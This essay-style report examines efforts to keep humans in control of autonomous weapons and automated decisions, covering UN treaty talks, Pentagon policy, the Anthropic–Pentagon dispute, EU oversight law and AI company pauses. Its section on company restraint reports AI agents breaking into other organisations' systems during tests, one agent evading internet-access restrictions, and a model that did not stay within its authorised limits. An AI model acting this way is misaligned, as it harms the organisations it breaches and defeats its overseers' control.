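At the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for negotiations. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, NPR reported in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. Opponents of a treaty argue that the laws of war already apply to these weapons. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom.

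The Red Cross says existing law is hard to apply to a weapon whose user may not know what it will hit, or when. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, told NPR that such a weapon may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender, and the law forbids attacking him in either case. Anews reported that the organisation wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

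The talks ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement that a group of experts would develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and would recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference's president told Swiss radio and television that the text says "develop" because some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Associated Press, in Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

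Supporters could instead take the talks elsewhere. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says campaigners have suggested the General Assembly, where one country can't block a vote. Countries that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines left the same consensus process in the 1990s and made their own treaty. The United States never joined, but NPR points out that over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles. An agreement may therefore influence a country that refuses to sign it.

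The landmine treaty also shows that countries may abandon a weapons ban when a neighbour threatens them. Russia never joined the treaty, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. They had kept to the ban for years while they felt fairly safe. Rules on autonomous weapons would probably face the same strain just when a war seemed likely.

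Governments can also accept a principle but oppose others' efforts to make it a rule. In 2025, the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9. The United Nations listed the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine, a year after the American and Chinese presidents endorsed a similar principle in Lima. Those four may have objected to other parts of the text, but their votes are a reason not to assume that governments that share a principle are close to a treaty.

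### What American policy requires

A country can restrict its own forces without its rivals' consent, and the United States already does to some extent. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapons must work as intended in realistic conditions, stay within geographical limits, allow people to end an engagement, and resist enemy manipulation. Officials must review new systems before the armed forces use them. The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the directive doesn't ban lethal autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

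The directive is also only a policy, so the executive can change it. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, in which he ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and referred to removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a letter with six questions (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

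Gallego was worried about harm to the United States as well as to civilians. American forces depend on bases in other countries. If a hastily tested weapon killed local people, the host government might close the base, so an enemy would have a reason to trick the weapon into killing them. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, and how it would prevent attacks on its own troops. If he is right, the United States has a self-interested reason to keep careful testing and human judgment, because dropping them could leave it weaker.

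The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Neither National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* nor Vincent's December report on the Pentagon's plans mentions a revised directive. This is only weak evidence that the Pentagon had not published one by then, because both were mainly about something else.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted rules that would put much of the directive into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The draft also forbids using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets. If Congress passed these rules, a defense secretary could no longer remove them by rewriting a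 policy.

The rules are less restrictive than they may sound, because they would let a weapon attack without approval as long as somebody could step in. It is unclear how an operator could do that once jamming had cut the link to a drone. The same draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office to ensure that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

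Hegseth's own plans point towards faster adoption. On 30 September, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the armed forces. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intends to nominate a commander by 7 January. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and Congress may have to grant the special budget powers Hegseth wants. According to Vincent, an internal memo says Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

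The command wouldn't necessarily remove people from decisions, since a pilot can steer a drone from far away. But its success will probably depend on how quickly it puts new systems into use, so its officers have little reason to defend a human check that slows that process. Hegseth named the project to create the command after the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbows helped defeat a larger French army, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war.

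### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose.

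Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that using them would endanger American soldiers and civilians. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to help make them more reliable. On surveillance, he objected that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anybody's life, and that the law had not caught up with this.

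Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of doing either. They objected to letting a private company decide which lawful actions the armed forces may take. Elected leaders and commanders answer for military operations, but nobody elected Amodei, and an officer in a crisis can't call a supplier to ask whether an operation complies with its terms.

The Pentagon's argument about authority is serious, because anyone who wants democratic control of the army should be uneasy if a company can veto its operations, even when the company's view is sensible. But the argument works only if the law contains adequate limits, and American law didn't require a person to approve an attack. Anthropic was trying to use a contract to fill a gap that Congress had left.

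On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the supply chain, a label usually meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although it accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its models for any lawful purpose.

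This is quite good evidence that one company can't hold back a determined customer for long. Anthropic lost business, and a rival was ready to replace it. If several suppliers had insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would have had more trouble, but it could still have trained its own models or used open ones that anyone can download.

### Human oversight in European law

Competitors within one economy are subject to common laws, which can require them to keep people in charge. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk systems include those that evaluate job applicants, decide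 who qualifies for credit, or help allocate public benefits. Employers, banks and agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

The law doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a bank could let software decide on loans while staff watched and intervened. The law leaves out most share trading and petrol pricing, and it doesn't apply to military systems.

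Where the Act does apply, it removes much of the competitive pressure. If every bank has to keep a human check, customers may wait longer, but no bank loses them to a faster rival. Foreign firms can't easily avoid the rule either, because the Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU. European exporters could still lose sales abroad to firms that face no such rule.

None of this is in force yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as judging applicants and borrowers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. The EU delayed them because the technical standards weren't ready and because European leaders wanted to lighten the burden on companies facing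 American and Chinese competition.

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Someone who has agreed to an automated loan decision, for example, can still put her case, contest the result and demand that a person review it.

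The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could employ someone to approve whatever the computer proposes. Courts have partly closed it. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court examined how Uber had deactivated drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. The court could reach that conclusion because it could require Uber to answer questions and hold poor answers against it, a power no inspector has over a foreign army.

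Lawmakers have also been loosening this rule. A 2025 British law allows solely automated decisions in many more cases, as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Both changes would make it easier to take people out of the initial decision, while still giving customers a hearing afterward. That may be a reasonable trade-off for reversible decisions, such as a refused loan.

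### Restraint among AI companies

AI companies are a useful test of voluntary restraint because they compete intensely and no law stops most of them from developing stronger models. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the next model. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is almost exactly what premise 3 predicts, since the company still thought that pausing could be right but didn't want to do it alone while others caught up.

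Five months later, companies began to pause anyway. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during its own tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted some outside evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, after another agent had evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models whenever they could use tools. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

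These pauses are evidence that competitors can sometimes slow down. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue without any assurance that others would wait. But most of the pauses were short or partial, and they followed accidents that had embarrassed the companies and drawn investigators' attention. Restraint can be in a company's interest when it bears much of the harm its own system causes, as in the version of the two-player game where each side suffers the harm from its own errors. The companies also kept competing. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, and Anthropic released two models that month.

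Some executives have asked for an arrangement that doesn't depend on each company's courage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

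Even a successful agreement to pause AI training would not keep people in charge of economic and military decisions. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and they need enormous data centres that outsiders can see from the air. But millions of firms and nearly 200 governments can hand decisions to an existing model, often by changing a setting. During a pause, banks could still replace their loan officers, and armies their operators, with models already available.

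OpenAI's September pause is somewhat more relevant, because it restricted what models could do as well as how capable they became. A model without tools can advise a person but can't send an order or move money by itself. OpenAI applied that limit only to its own most capable models, not to customers' use of older ones. Slower development would give regulators more time to write rules for banks and armies before more capable systems arrive. Governments in Geneva have given themselves until the end of 2028 to decide whether their rules should be binding.
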